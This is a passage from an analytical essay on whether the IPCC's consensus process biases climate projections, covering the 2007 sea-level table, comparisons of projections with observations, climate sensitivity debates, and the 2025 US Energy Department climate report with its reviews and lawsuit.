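The 2013 report stated with medium confidence that if parts of the Antarctic ice sheet resting on rock below sea level began to collapse, this would add no more than several tenths of a metre to sea level this century. The summary now gave a rough size for the missing term, but readers still had to add it themselves.

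The Sixth Assessment went further by describing a *storyline* alongside its "likely" range, which included only processes that could be projected with at least medium confidence. A storyline is an account of how events could unfold, without a firm probability attached. In this one, floating ice shelves break up earlier than expected, tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight, and Greenland also loses ice faster than projected. The summary stated with low confidence that a rise approaching 2 m by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions. A figure showed this high-end case as a dashed curve above the "likely" range, with a note that the curve was not part of that range.

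This addresses much of the 2007 criticism, since the number and the warning now appear in the same picture. The IPCC also adopted part of the advice on special reports, and Oppenheimer helped lead the sea-level chapter of the 2019 report. It kept full assessments and did not set up competing teams.

The projections can still be separated from the storyline when others reuse them. The European Environment Agency's *Observed and projected change in global mean sea level* uses a chart of the Sixth Assessment's projections that includes only the processes with at least medium confidence. That choice is defensible for a chart, and it is clearly labelled. But a planner who copies the chart omits the storyline, much as journalists omitted the caveat in 2007.

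### Projections against measurements

The longest available test is of an older IPCC report. In 2025, Tulane University geologist Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues compared the IPCC's sea-level projections from the mid-1990s with three decades of satellite measurements. The sea had risen by nearly 9 cm, and the IPCC had projected almost 8 cm (Plaisance, 2025, *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*). Törnqvist was "quite amazed" by how close the projection was, given how crude the early models were.

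The projected total was more accurate than its components, though. The old projection underestimated the contribution of the ice sheets by more than 2 cm, and Greenland alone has added nearly 2 cm. As the total was only about 1 cm too low, the estimates of other contributions must have been too high. These errors happened to partly offset each other, which is little reassurance for the rest of the century, when the ice sheets could supply a growing share of the rise.

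Other reports were less accurate. The first assessment, in 1990, projected more sea-level rise than occurred. Brysse and colleagues note that the 2001 report projected a rise of less than 2 mm a year, while the measured rate from 1993 to 2006 was 3.3 mm. The gap is large, but natural swings in the ocean can affect the measured rate over a period as short as 14 years.

Later measurements offer a rough check on the 2007 report too. Its central estimate for a mid-range scenario was that the sea would be rising by 3.8 mm a year in the 2090s. The World Meteorological Organization put the actual rate for 2013–2022 at about 4.6 mm a year. The sea was therefore already rising about as fast as the report had projected for the end of the century. This doesn't refute the projection, because the report had warned that natural variation could shift the rate in any decade by about 1 mm a year.

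Missing ice flow can't account for every shortfall. When Rahmstorf compared the models with the measured sea-level rise of 1961–2003, the "modelled" figure already included observed ice loss and was still a third too low. The remaining gap had another cause, perhaps errors in the measurements.

Newer research tests the projections place by place. *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* (Camargo, Malagón-Santos and colleagues, February 2026) uses older projections because the latest set starts around 2020, leaving too few years to check. *Relative sea level projections constrained by historical trends at tide gauge sites* (Perrette and Mengel, 2025) reports that existing local projections often don't match past records, and presents a model that has to fit those records.

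These comparisons cannot test the upper tail of the projections, because thirty years of moderate rise would look much the same with or without a small chance of an Antarctic collapse after 2070. How well the projections match the measurements therefore cannot by itself show whether leaving out the fast ice processes was the right decision.

### Consensus, missing models or omission

The authors had no firm number for faster ice flow in 2007 because they lacked the models to calculate one. No procedure, including voting or publishing minority reports, could have produced a firm number, though a minority might have offered its own rough figure.

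It doesn't explain why they printed a total from which that term was largely missing. That choice of presentation best explains why so many readers took 59 cm as a maximum. It followed from a habit of putting what models can calculate in the table and describing everything else in the text. A single scientist with the same habit could have produced the same table.

Consensus probably still served as one standard for deciding what to quantify. Lack of agreement about the size of the ice processes was among the stated reasons for not giving an estimate. This resembles the invented port panel's rule of reporting only what every expert accepts. The 2007 case is milder because many ice experts had no confident estimate to suppress and the summary mentioned the missing term.

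The later reports can be used to check the stronger claim that consensus procedures produce low numbers. Governments approved the 2021 summary line by line, much as they had approved the 2007 one. The scientists who drafted it had better models, more published estimates and years of criticism of the 2007 table to draw on. They and the governments agreed to include a rise of nearly 2 m, in which the scientists had low confidence.

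## Whether consensus pushes estimates down

Critics who call the IPCC too cautious may mean that its central estimates are too low, that it gives too little weight to the upper tail, or that it words its findings more weakly than the evidence allows. They often offer evidence for one of these claims as though it supported all three, but each can be true without the others. For example, a panel can have a good central estimate and still neglect the upper tail, or it can report accurate numbers but word its findings too weakly.

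### What would count as evidence

About half of all good central estimates turn out too low, so a single low one doesn't show bias. A bias would produce a long run of low estimates. If ten independent quantities all came out above the IPCC's central estimates, luck would be a poor explanation, because the chance of that with unbiased estimates is about one in a thousand. Seven or more out of ten would be much weaker evidence, since the chance of that is about one in six.

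The IPCC's "likely" ranges allow another test. Suppose it has published 30 of them for unrelated quantities, each with a 66% chance of containing the outcome. About 20 outcomes should fall inside the ranges, five above and five below. If only ten fell inside and the other 20 split evenly between above and below, the authors were overconfident, but their estimates weren't systematically too low. If the estimates were systematically too low, most of the misses would be above the ranges.

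Several underestimates are stronger evidence than one that consensus pushes estimates down only if the quantities are independent. When the ocean takes up more heat than expected, seawater expands more and ice shelves thin faster, so one error about heat uptake can look like three separate underestimates.

The upper tail is harder to check. Only one outcome in 20 should exceed the top of a 90% range, so it takes many outcomes to tell a true rate of 5% from one of 15%. Many of the important ranges are also for 2100, so they can't be checked yet. The evidence therefore has to be indirect. It could show that scientists knew about a process but left it out of the numbers, or that experts' own estimates were higher than those in the report they worked on.

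Someone could test the wording by counting how many of the findings that the IPCC once called "likely" proved correct. The result would be hard to interpret, because the IPCC's definition of "likely" also covers findings that an author is 97% sure of.

A low estimate also doesn't show that consensus caused it. To show that, one has to compare the report with what its authors each believed, or with what individual scientists were publishing at the time.

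### Why a panel might lean low

Scientists may be penalized more for raising a false alarm than for missing a real danger. Suppose an author expects blame for each centimetre of error in a forecast, and three times as much per centimetre if the forecast is too high. The author then minimizes expected blame by publishing a figure that they think the outcome has a 75% chance of exceeding. In general, if the penalty per unit is *a* for overshooting and *b* for undershooting, the forecast x that minimizes the expected penalty satisfies F(x) = b/(a + b), where F(x) is the author's own probability that the outcome will be x or less. With equal penalties, x is the median. Unequal penalties can therefore lead authors to give low estimates even if they never meet to reach a consensus.

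In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), James Hansen, then a climate scientist at NASA, gave a personal account of this pressure. He had testified in a lawsuit that carmakers brought against California's air regulator. Their lawyer asked him to name a glaciologist who publicly agreed that the sea was likely to rise more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. He couldn't think of one on the spot, although he had sensed deep concern in private conversations.

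In 1978 John Mercer warned that burning fossil fuels could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet. Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called this warning alarmist as more authoritative, and he suspected a "John Mercer effect". After Hansen and his colleagues published a paper in 1981 on the likely effects of fossil fuels, the US Department of Energy reversed a decision to fund their research.

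Hansen admitted that he couldn't prove scientists were holding back. His best evidence is what participants at a conference in the late 1980s told a reporter about his testimony to Congress that human-made warming had begun. They thought most of those present would agree in a secret ballot that it probably had, but said Hansen was saying "things that we are reluctant to say ourselves". This shows a gap between private belief and public statement, but the gap was about whether warming had started, not how large it would be, and the IPCC had not yet published a report. Hansen didn't want the IPCC to change. He thought its caution was probably necessary in a document that so many countries had to accept, and he asked the US National Academy of Sciences to report separately on the ice sheets.

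In 2013, Brysse and colleagues generalized the idea into a hypothesis they called "erring on the side of least drama". One of their main cases is a failed warning about Arctic ozone. In January 1992, NASA scientists found greatly raised levels of chlorine monoxide over the Arctic, a sign that severe ozone loss could follow when sunlight returned. In February the agency warned that a hole like the Antarctic one could open that spring. But the late winter was warmer than expected, so the cloud particles on which the key reactions take place did not form, and no hole appeared.

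The *Washington Times* accused NASA of crying wolf about an Arctic ozone hole, and a scientist at another US agency hinted at "Chicken Little research". A NASA spokesman said the agency would not issue another press release "until we have a complete story to tell". In early 2011, after an unusually long cold spell, an Arctic ozone hole comparable to some Antarctic ones did open.

The case is good evidence that false alarms harm those who raise them, but weaker evidence about the IPCC, because it shows a space agency becoming careful with press releases. Brysse and colleagues connect it to the IPCC through interviews with two ozone specialists. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped to discover the Antarctic hole, suggested that scientists' own best guesses about future climate were often worse than those in the IPCC's reports. Neil Harris, who contributed to two IPCC assessments, said that every report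 had underemphasized the more extreme possibilities. He partly blamed the attacks on Ben Santer after the Madrid session of 1995. These remarks at least compare the reports with what scientists believed, but two people's impressions can't establish a pattern. The penalties for overestimating and underestimating may also have become more equal since then, because the scientists behind the IPCC's 2007 sea-level estimate faced years of criticism for publishing a number that was too low.

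Brysse and her colleagues think that, besides political attacks, scientists' own norms of restraint and detachment contribute to the bias by making them demand more evidence for a dramatic claim than for a dull one. They cite the debate over whether a meteorite killed the dinosaurs, which had no industry lobby behind it. Many geologists resisted the idea in the 1980s, and one palaeontologist said his colleagues preferred the explanation that caused "minimum astonishment". The usual 95% threshold for statistical significance has a similar effect, since it guards against seeing effects that aren't there and does much less to avoid missing real ones.

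The obvious problem with the dinosaur example is that the dramatic claim turned out to be right. Scientists also resist dramatic claims that turn out to be wrong, but nobody describes those cases as excessive restraint.

Unequal penalties and norms of restraint can lower estimates even without a committee. Consensus can lower them further if the most cautious member has a veto. Suppose authors' best estimates of sea-level rise average 1 m, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, and the group publishes only what the member with the lowest estimate will accept. With ten authors, the lowest estimate will typically be about 0.69 m. With 20 authors it will be about 0.63 m, so a bigger panel would give a lower answer from the same distribution of opinions. But this assumes that objectors always want a smaller number. A member can just as well reject a low figure as unsupported, and then the group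 ends up with a wider range or no figure.

The last suggested cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already heard. If the accepted value is 3°C and new evidence points to 4°C, an anchored panel might move only to 3.5°C. It would be just as slow to move down if the evidence pointed to 2°C. Brysse and colleagues accept that anchoring can bias estimates in either direction, so they think something else must explain a consistent bias in one direction.

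### The record on central estimates

The argument that the IPCC consistently underestimates change is based on several comparisons of its projections with later measurements, most of them from 2007 to 2009. Sea level had risen faster than two of the first three reports projected. The *Copenhagen Diagnosis*, a 2009 update by a group of climate scientists, added that summer Arctic sea ice, rainfall in already wet regions and carbon dioxide emissions had all changed faster than expected. Brysse and colleagues found hardly any overestimates, but acknowledged that the comparisons were few and used substantially overlapping data.

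Global temperature doesn't fit the pattern. Even *Climate Scientists Erring on the Side of Least Drama* (dana1981, 2013), a sympathetic summary on the website Skeptical Science, called the IPCC's temperature projections "exceptionally accurate". The most thorough check since then is *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020). It compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001, including those in the first three IPCC reports, with measured warming from each projection's publication until 2017 or until the projection ended. It counted a projection as consistent with measured warming if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero.

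Ten of the 17 projections passed, including all three from the IPCC. Of the seven that failed, four were too warm and three were too cool.

A projection can fail because the model is wrong or because people emitted more or less than its authors assumed. To separate these, the team also compared warming per unit of *forcing*, the change in the Earth's energy balance due to greenhouse gases and other human influences. They calculated

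implied response = F₂ₓ × ΔT/ΔF

where ΔT is the warming, ΔF is the change in forcing, and F₂ₓ is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, about 3.7 watts per square metre. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with the observations. The best-known failure was the middle scenario that Hansen and colleagues published in 1988, which overestimated later warming by about 54%. Much of that came from assuming that forcing would grow faster than it did, and after the correction the projection passed. One scenario in their 1981 paper, the paper that had preceded the loss of funding, matched the measured warming more closely than any other projection.

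Hausfather and colleagues concluded that the models did not systematically overestimate or underestimate warming. This is strong evidence, but only about warming. The models also shared a lot of physics, so the 17 projections amount to far fewer than 17 independent tests, and most of them came from individual research groups rather than a panel. Wide uncertainties also make it easier for a projection to count as "consistent" with observations.

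The rest of the record is patchier:

| Quantity | What happened | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Global temperature, to 2017 | Ten of 17 projections consistent | None overall |
| Sea level | Faster than projected in two of the first three IPCC reports | Too low |
| Arctic summer sea ice, to 2012 | Shrank faster than in any model in the 2007 report | Too low |
| Rainfall in wet regions | Intensified faster than predicted | Too low |
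| Carbon dioxide emissions in the 2000s | Tracked the IPCC's highest scenarios | Too low |
| Carbon dioxide in the air, older models | Most projected too much, some by 40 parts per million | Too high |
| Strongest hurricanes | IPCC close to a later review by ten experts | None clear |
| Himalayan glaciers | IPCC gave 2035 for their disappearance | Far too alarming |

Excluding temperature and hurricanes, four estimates were too low and two were too high. A fair coin lands heads at least four times out of six about a third of the time. The quantities were also not chosen at random, and several are related, so even this small lean toward low estimates may be an accident of which ones were chosen. The emissions row reflects how fast China's economy grew before the financial crisis and has little to do with climate science.

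Arctic sea ice is the best example of a low estimate outside sea level. The 2007 minimum was well below the IPCC's worst case, and a new record followed in 2012. But no model in the 2007 report had simulated such a fast decline, so the authors could not have reached a low estimate by rejecting a higher model result. The available comparison also ends in a record year, which makes the underestimate look larger. Some researchers then made the opposite error and predicted that the summer ice would vanish within years.

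The IPCC's 2007 report on impacts wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers were "very likely" to disappear by 2035. According to *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2019), the intended date was about three centuries away. The sentence was in a chapter on Asia, not in the SPM. The mistake shows that IPCC authors can err toward alarm, but it happened because the date wasn't properly checked, so it is little evidence of what happens when experts bargain over a number. The scandal that followed does fit the theory of unequal penalties, since few errors toward reassurance have hurt the IPCC as much.

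The evidence doesn't support the claim that the IPCC's central estimates are generally too low. Some were low, particularly for ice, but the one with the longest and best record was about right.

### Climate sensitivity and the faster warming of the 2020s

Equilibrium climate sensitivity should be a good place to look for anchoring, because the accepted figure has hardly moved in over 40 years. In 1979 a US National Academy of Sciences panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney put it near 3°C, with a range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C. The IPCC gave the same range in its first three reports, raised the bottom to 2°C in 2007, and lowered it back to 1.5°C in 2013. Only the 2021 report narrowed the range much, and its best estimate was again 3°C.

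This history could come from a panel anchored to its first answer or from one whose first answer was about right. Measurements can't yet show which. *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow* (2025) gives two reasons: the strength of the feedbacks that amplify warming depends on which parts of the planet warm first, and aerosols, which mostly cool the climate, have masked some of the warming caused by greenhouse gases.

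Hansen thinks aerosols have hidden much of the warming. In *Global Warming Has Accelerated* (2025), Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues tried to explain why global temperature jumped by more than 0.4°C in two years. They attributed about half of the jump to El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, and most of the rest to a 2020 limit on sulphur in ship fuel. Less sulphur meant fewer aerosols, so clouds reflected less sunlight.

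Aerosols offset some of the warming from greenhouse gases, so the observed warming depends on the net forcing from both and on how sensitive the climate is to it. If aerosol cooling stayed constant from 1970 to 2005, greenhouse gases alone drove the warming of those years, and a sensitivity of about 3°C fits. If aerosol cooling grew, the net forcing increased more slowly, and the same warming implies a higher sensitivity. Hansen and Kharecha (2025), in *Global Warming Has Accelerated. Why?*, report that one aerosol model, in which the cooling grew by almost 0.5 watts per square metre, implies a sensitivity of about 4.5°C, and that another implies about 6°C. They argue that some estimates near 3°C are circular because they assume aerosol cooling was steady.

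They settled on 4.5°C by adjusting two unknowns, the sensitivity and the growth in aerosol cooling, to match two observations, the total warming since 1850 and the rate from 1970 to 2005. With as many unknowns as observations, some combination will usually fit, so the fit can't confirm the 4.5°C estimate. That estimate depends on their other evidence, from past ice ages and from satellites showing that the Earth has darkened since 2000. By August 2025, in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Hansen and Kharecha were more than 99% confident that the true value is substantially above 3°C.

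Many colleagues were unconvinced. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, a former co-chair of the IPCC's physical science group, said the analysis called for "a great deal of vigilance", according to The Wire. In Salon's *A recent report finds climate change is accelerating faster than predicted* (2025), the climate scientist Michael Mann cited research that had found no acceleration. Mann and Ken Caldeira also pointed to an analysis by Zeke Hausfather, which found that recent temperatures were consistent with existing models. Hansen replied that the models differ so much that reality is bound to fall somewhere among them. His complaint is reasonable and applies to any test of calibration, because a panel can always be right if its ranges are wide enough.

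The evidence on acceleration has since moved toward Hansen's position. *Global warming has accelerated significantly* (Foster and Rahmstorf, 2026) found a statistically significant increase in the rate of warming after removing the estimated effects of El Niño, volcanoes and the sun. newmobility.news' *One more warning* (2026) gives their figures as about 0.2°C per decade between 1970 and 2015 and about 0.35°C since. *Key indicators of global climate change 2025* (2026) gives a lower estimate of about 0.27°C per decade for human-induced warming, and a critical discussion on RealClimate reported only "some evidence for acceleration".

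Faster warming doesn't by itself mean a higher climate sensitivity. Record greenhouse gas emissions and falling aerosol cooling would speed up warming even if the sensitivity were 3°C. Foster and Rahmstorf did not investigate the causes of the acceleration, and they said in the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Significant acceleration of global warming since 2015* that an increasing rate of warming was within the scope of current models.

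If Hansen's estimate of 4.5°C is right, the IPCC's best estimate of sensitivity is a third too low, a serious error in a central estimate. But 4.5°C is inside the 2021 report's 90% range of 2–5°C, so it would not show that the IPCC gave too little probability to high values. Hansen and Kharecha mainly blame the IPCC's heavy reliance on climate models, compared with evidence from past climates and current observations, rather than the search for agreement.

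### Counting cautious words

The most detailed evidence on wording comes from Herrando-Pérez and colleagues, who counted 3,191 terms of calibrated language in the IPCC's 2013 physical science report. In its Summary for Policymakers, 59% of the confidence ratings were medium or lower, and 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely", which are among the weaker ones available. The strongest categories, such as "virtually certain", never made up more than 8% of the terms in the summaries or the main text of the chapters. The researchers called this tone "remarkably conservative" and contrasted it with scientists' overwhelming agreement that humans are changing the climate.

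They proposed three causes. IPCC guidance asks authors to report unlikely but damaging outcomes, which adds low probabilities to the text. Climate research often deals with one clear effect that has many uncertain contributors. And constant attacks from contrarians may have made authors defensive, a process psychologists call *seepage*.

The first two causes weaken the case for the word "conservative". For example, the report states as fact that total radiative forcing is positive, then rates the contributions of ten separate influences, four with high or very high confidence and six with medium or low. Counting these ratings makes the report look unsure, though its authors have no doubt that the total is positive. The IPCC also lets authors state established facts without any calibrated term, so the count often omits the most certain findings.

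Counting the terms can't show that they are too weak, because a report on unsettled questions should use "medium confidence" often. To show that, the team would have had to check how many of the findings rated "medium" or "likely" later held up, which they didn't do. They explicitly treated whether the IPCC underestimates the quantities themselves as a separate question.

Some of the IPCC's wording has become much stronger. The IPCC called it "likely" in 2001 that humans had caused most of the recent warming, "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013. Confidence in a true claim should rise as evidence accumulates, so this change would be expected whether the earlier reports were too cautious or matched the evidence at the time. Other wording has weakened. In 2007 the IPCC thought it "more likely than not" that humans had contributed to stronger tropical storms, but by 2012 it had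 only "low confidence" in this.

The better evidence of weak wording comes from the approval sessions, where governments have diluted some sentences, mostly about policy, including the one on the cost of solar and wind power. No one has yet tested whether the wording on the physical science is too weak. Readers may also take "likely" to mean 66% when the authors meant something closer to 90%, a simpler problem that the IPCC could fix by printing the numbers next to the words.

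### The upper tail

In *The best case for worst case scenarios* (2019), the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt rejected the least-drama hypothesis and called its examples "weak tea". He argued that the ice-sheet and ozone cases show that scientists prefer quantitative to qualitative reasoning and should state more clearly what their predictions depend on. If he is right, the 2007 sea-level authors would also have left out equally uncertain good news.

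Schmidt also argued that scientists reject dramatic claims for ordinary reasons. He had criticized forecasts of imminent Arctic ice loss because they extended a curve with no physical basis. He also thought a 2008 forecast of global cooling was poorly grounded, and critics of that forecast were not playing down warming. He conceded that the reticence hypothesis is hard to refute, since reticent scientists won't say they are holding back.

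A commenter under the article who signed as "stefan", apparently Stefan Rahmstorf, defended part of the hypothesis. He wrote that scientists who make dramatic predictions are exceptions and risk ridicule and attack. He also suggested that writing by consensus plausibly favours "the lowest common denominator", which would exclude even plausible worst cases. Another reader, Urs Neu, argued that if scientists restrict themselves to what their models can simulate, they may give a biased picture of the worst case, whatever their motives. His is probably the more important point.

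Whether Neu is right depends on which direction the missing processes would move the estimates. If some would raise the total and others would lower it, leaving them all out makes a range too narrow without shifting it. But the ice-flow term missing from the 2007 sea-level table could add far more than it could subtract. The same is true of the permafrost carbon missing from that report's projections. Frozen ground holds about 1,700 billion tonnes of carbon, more than twice as much as the atmosphere, and can add to warming as it thaws. These omissions would have made the upper tail too thin even if no author had been afraid of seeming dramatic.

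Dramatic results that somebody has quantified can help separate Schmidt's explanation from the least-drama hypothesis. If IPCC authors distrust only what they can't calculate, they should take such results seriously. Brysse and colleagues cite a 2005 experiment in which thousands of runs of simplified climate models gave a nearly 5% probability of a sensitivity above 8°C, and they complain that the 2007 assessment hardly pursued what this would mean. That favours their hypothesis a little. But the 2013 report called a sensitivity above 6°C "very unlikely", which allows a chance of up to 10%, so the IPCC had not ruled out such values.

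Numerical estimates can also understate the risk of an extreme outcome. Hansen and Kharecha describe a study that used eight leading climate models to estimate the chance that the Atlantic overturning circulation, which carries heat northward, will collapse. The estimate was below 1% if warming stays under about 5°C. Hansen objects that the models probably add too little meltwater from the ice sheets. His own group expects a shutdown within 20 to 30 years unless warming slows. That forecast may well be wrong, but his objection doesn't depend on it. If all eight models add too little meltwater, their agreement doesn't show that the risk is low.

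Of the three claims, therefore, only the one about the upper tail holds up, and only where scientists knew of a process that could make things worse, had no model of it, and put numbers only on the rest. That isn't true of every IPCC range, and the 2021 storyline dealt with much of the problem for sea level. Individual scientists also commonly leave out what they can't model. Consensus adds to this because the whole author team must agree on a rough number for a poorly understood danger, so a few people who won't accept it can keep it out.

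## Dissent published outside the IPCC

Oppenheimer and Hansen argue that the IPCC understates how bad climate change could become. Other critics say it excludes scientists who expect less warming or less harm. The IPCC prints no minority reports, so these critics have published their dissent elsewhere. In July 2025, five of them published theirs through the US Department of Energy.

### Curry and Webster on agreement that people seek

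Judith Curry and Peter Webster, climate scientists then at Georgia Tech, set out this complaint in a 2013 paper. Curry had earlier posted a draft of the argument as *No consensus on consensus*. It starts from the philosopher Keith Lehrer's view that agreement among experts is a reason to believe something only if the experts didn't set out to agree, and that consensus becomes "conspiratorial and irrelevant" if they aimed at it. Curry concludes that the IPCC's search for consensus adds no intellectual weight to its findings, but accepts that the findings may still be correct.

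Lehrer's standard seems too strict. People who try to agree can fail, as the IPCC's authors did in 2007, when they reported no consensus on the size of the fast ice processes. If a group sometimes fails to agree, the agreements it does reach are some evidence.

The draft makes a better case when it explains how a panel could become too confident. It cites the philosopher Thomas Kelly, who argues that people find fallacies more easily in arguments for conclusions they reject. A panel that already leans one way will therefore examine contrary papers more closely. Kelly also argues that as more colleagues give their opinions, those opinions can outweigh the evidence.

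An invented example shows how the second effect works. Ten authors start at even odds on a claim, then read the same study, which raises each author's odds to 3 to 1, or 75% confidence. If each author then counts the other nine opinions as independent evidence, the odds rise to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. But the panel still has only one study, so the right odds are 3 to 1. No real panel is this naive, but a milder version of the mistake would make authors more confident than their evidence allows.

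Curry also cites the InterAcademy Council, which reviewed the IPCC in 2010 and warned that informal ways of reaching consensus often put too little weight on the tails of a distribution. This applies to both tails, and the draft quotes Oppenheimer's 2007 article in support. The groupthink argument is therefore a reason to expect wider ranges, but not less warming.

Critics who say that consensus excludes people at the lower end need evidence that qualified scientists with that view could not take part in the IPCC. Curry's draft offers mostly personal experience of colleagues who considered how a statement would affect their ability to defend the consensus. Any exclusion is at least incomplete, since John Christy, a prominent sceptic, was a lead author of the IPCC's 2001 physical science report, and Ross McKitrick, another prominent sceptic, has reviewed many IPCC drafts by invitation.

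The Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change, an early rival to the IPCC, published reports in 2009 and 2011 that disputed the IPCC's main conclusions, with a list of more than 30,000 scientists who did not support those conclusions. The list has the same flaw as Kevin Rudd's "4,000 scientists", since a signature doesn't show that the signer has studied the question.

### Christy's alternatives

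In a 2010 commentary in *Nature*, Christy, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Alabama in Huntsville, suggested replacing the IPCC's huge periodic reports with a Wikipedia-style online assessment that authors would update continuously. Learned societies would choose small groups of lead authors for fixed terms. They would referee controversies, but the text would include input from all sides, with links to the data.

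In 2017 Christy asked a committee of the US House of Representatives to fund "red teams", groups that would look for faults in the prevailing account. He told the committee to expect some very different conclusions about human influence on the climate.

Under the Wikipedia model, opponents would have to answer each other in one document, overseen by editors neither side had picked. A red team writes alone, and if its sponsor already knows what it will conclude, readers can't learn much from its report about the state of the evidence. The Energy Department's 2025 report, which Christy helped write, was much closer to the red-team model.

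### Five authors for the energy secretary

Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, assembled the group, called the Climate Working Group. In the foreword, which Curry (2025) reproduced on her blog, Wright wrote that media coverage leaves many people with an "exaggerated or incomplete" view of climate change. He had therefore asked "a diverse team of independent experts" to summarize the science. The members were Christy, Curry, McKitrick, Steven Koonin and Roy Spencer. McKitrick is an economist, Koonin is a physicist and former undersecretary of the department, and Spencer works with Christy in Huntsville. WYSU (2025), an American public radio station, reported that all five had questioned the consensus that climate change poses huge threats.

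On 19 April 2025, a political appointee told the group's members that their "exact charge" was to update the science relevant to the *endangerment finding*, according to department emails excerpted in Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026). The finding was the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 2009 decision that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, and it was the basis for US limits on those gases. On 24 April 2025, the appointee wrote that the EPA would wait for the group's work and include it in its rulemaking.

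McKitrick (2026), in *Clearing up some misconceptions about the DoE report*, denies that anyone ordered the group to attack the finding. He writes that the members demanded and got complete editorial independence, and never met the EPA's team. The published email excerpts are consistent with that, since they set a topic and a deadline but no conclusion. However, Wright had chosen five people whose opinions were already public, so he had little need to ask for a conclusion.

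The group's 141-page report appeared on 29 July 2025. The group accepts that carbon dioxide causes warming. According to the Department of Energy's summary, the report's main findings are that this warming "appears to be less damaging economically than commonly believed" and that aggressive cuts in emissions could do more harm than good. The group also found that US historical data don't support claims that hurricanes, tornadoes, floods and droughts have become more frequent or intense. It expected US policy to have a direct effect on the global climate too small to detect.

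### The reviews

Waldman (2026) reports in *DOE scientists blasted climate report ordered up by boss* that some of the department scientists who read the report before publication called it misleading, unjustified and hypocritical. RealClimate's *A peek behind the curtain* (2026) calls the group's replies almost entirely without substance and the resulting edits trivial. RealClimate's writers have long opposed the five authors, but the post links to the emails, so readers can check its account.

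The Department of Energy's *Notice of availability* (2025) called the report a draft and asked the public for comments. More than 2,300 had arrived by the last day. McKitrick argues that this made the process far more transparent than the IPCC's, because the IPCC picks its authors privately and forbids reviewers to share drafts before publication. Outsiders could indeed comment openly on the department's draft, but the IPCC names its authors before they start writing, while the department kept the group's existence quiet for months. In an email that RealClimate quotes, Koonin urged the others to keep most messages off the department's addresses, which are subject to freedom of information requests.

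The most detailed response was a 439-page review that 85 scientists, led by Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp, wrote in 30 days. In *The Fix Is Still In*, Dessler (2026) lists the review's main charges against the report as selective quotation, omission of contrary results and simple errors. The news site Carbon Brief (2025) asked scientists cited in the report to check how it had used their work. It also found that the report's five authors had written almost 10% of its 350 references themselves. Curry (2025) acknowledged that nearly all the comments Carbon Brief received described passages as misleading, but said most of the factual errors were things like misspelt names.

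The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published their own 135-page assessment. It concluded that the evidence linking emissions to public harm had grown stronger since 2009, according to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*.

The American Meteorological Society listed five "foundational flaws", including that the authors were unrepresentative of experts in the field. Curry replied that representativeness is a political consideration, not a scientific one. This is a fair defence of an individual argument, whose truth doesn't depend on who makes it. But the foreword presents the document as a summary of "the current state of climate science", and readers of such a summary want to know what experts in the field think, so the defence is a poor one here.

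Curry praised Dessler and Kopp for "behaving like scientists" and called their review exactly the kind of response the group had hoped for. After skimming it, she wrote that she wouldn't change any of the report's conclusions, but she had already drafted changes to the text, partly in response to other critics. The changes included cuts to the section on the sun and a new paragraph on tornadoes, which now tend to come earlier in the season and farther east.

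### A dispute about tide gauges

Published dissent can add to the debate, as it did in the argument over sea level. The group wrote that US tide gauges "in aggregate show no obvious acceleration" beyond the historical average rate. Dessler and Kopp's team argued over 20 pages that the acceleration exists. Curry answered with a new paper that tested local records separately and found no statistically significant acceleration at about 95% of suitable locations.

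That answer is weaker than it looks, because a single gauge is noisy. If sea-level rise were accelerating at each of 100 gauges by half the standard error of that gauge's estimate, a two-sided test at the 5% level would detect the acceleration at only about eight of them. Averaging 100 independent gauges divides the standard error by 10, so the same acceleration would be five standard errors from zero. Real gauges share currents and weather, which makes the gain smaller. But the group's claim was about the aggregate, and a count of individual locations is poor evidence about the aggregate.

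Roger Pielke Jr., who found strong and weak claims in both documents, objected to a related statement in the review by Dessler and Kopp's team, that a lack of statistically significant trends "does not mean that changes are not occurring". Pielke replied that it means exactly that, because the IPCC defines climate change as an identifiable change. He is right about the definition, but the reviewers' inference holds because a test that would usually miss a real change can't show that there is none.

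Neither side persuaded the other, but an outsider can now see what they disagree about. That would have been much harder if the five had only complained that the IPCC ignored them.

### How the lawsuit ended

The advocacy groups Environmental Defense Fund and Union of Concerned Scientists sued on 12 August 2025 under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires committees that advise the US government to work in public and have fairly balanced membership. In its complaint, the Environmental Defense Fund (2025) alleged that the department had formed the group in secret and that no member agreed with the scientific majority. In September, Wright dissolved the group, writing that the result had "exceeded my expectations".

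On 17 September, William Young, a federal judge in Massachusetts, refused to issue a preliminary injunction but ruled that the Act applied to the group (Young 2025, *Order*). He said that calling the report a mere review of the literature "borders on sophistry". According to Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, he refused the injunction because the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm, since they had already commented on the report and could challenge any later regulation based on it.

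By January 2026 the department had conceded that it was liable, as the Environmental Defense Fund (2026) noted in a brief. Young made it release the disputed emails, including the names of the staff who had reviewed the draft. The final judgment, issued on 30 January, declared that the group was not exempt from the Act and that releasing the records had remedied the harm (Climate Litigation Database, *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*). Young dismissed the EPA from the case because he saw "no persuasive evidence" that anyone outside the department had broken the Act. He did not annul the report (Discover Wildlife, *Climate scientist whose work shaped modern climate science says US government report*).

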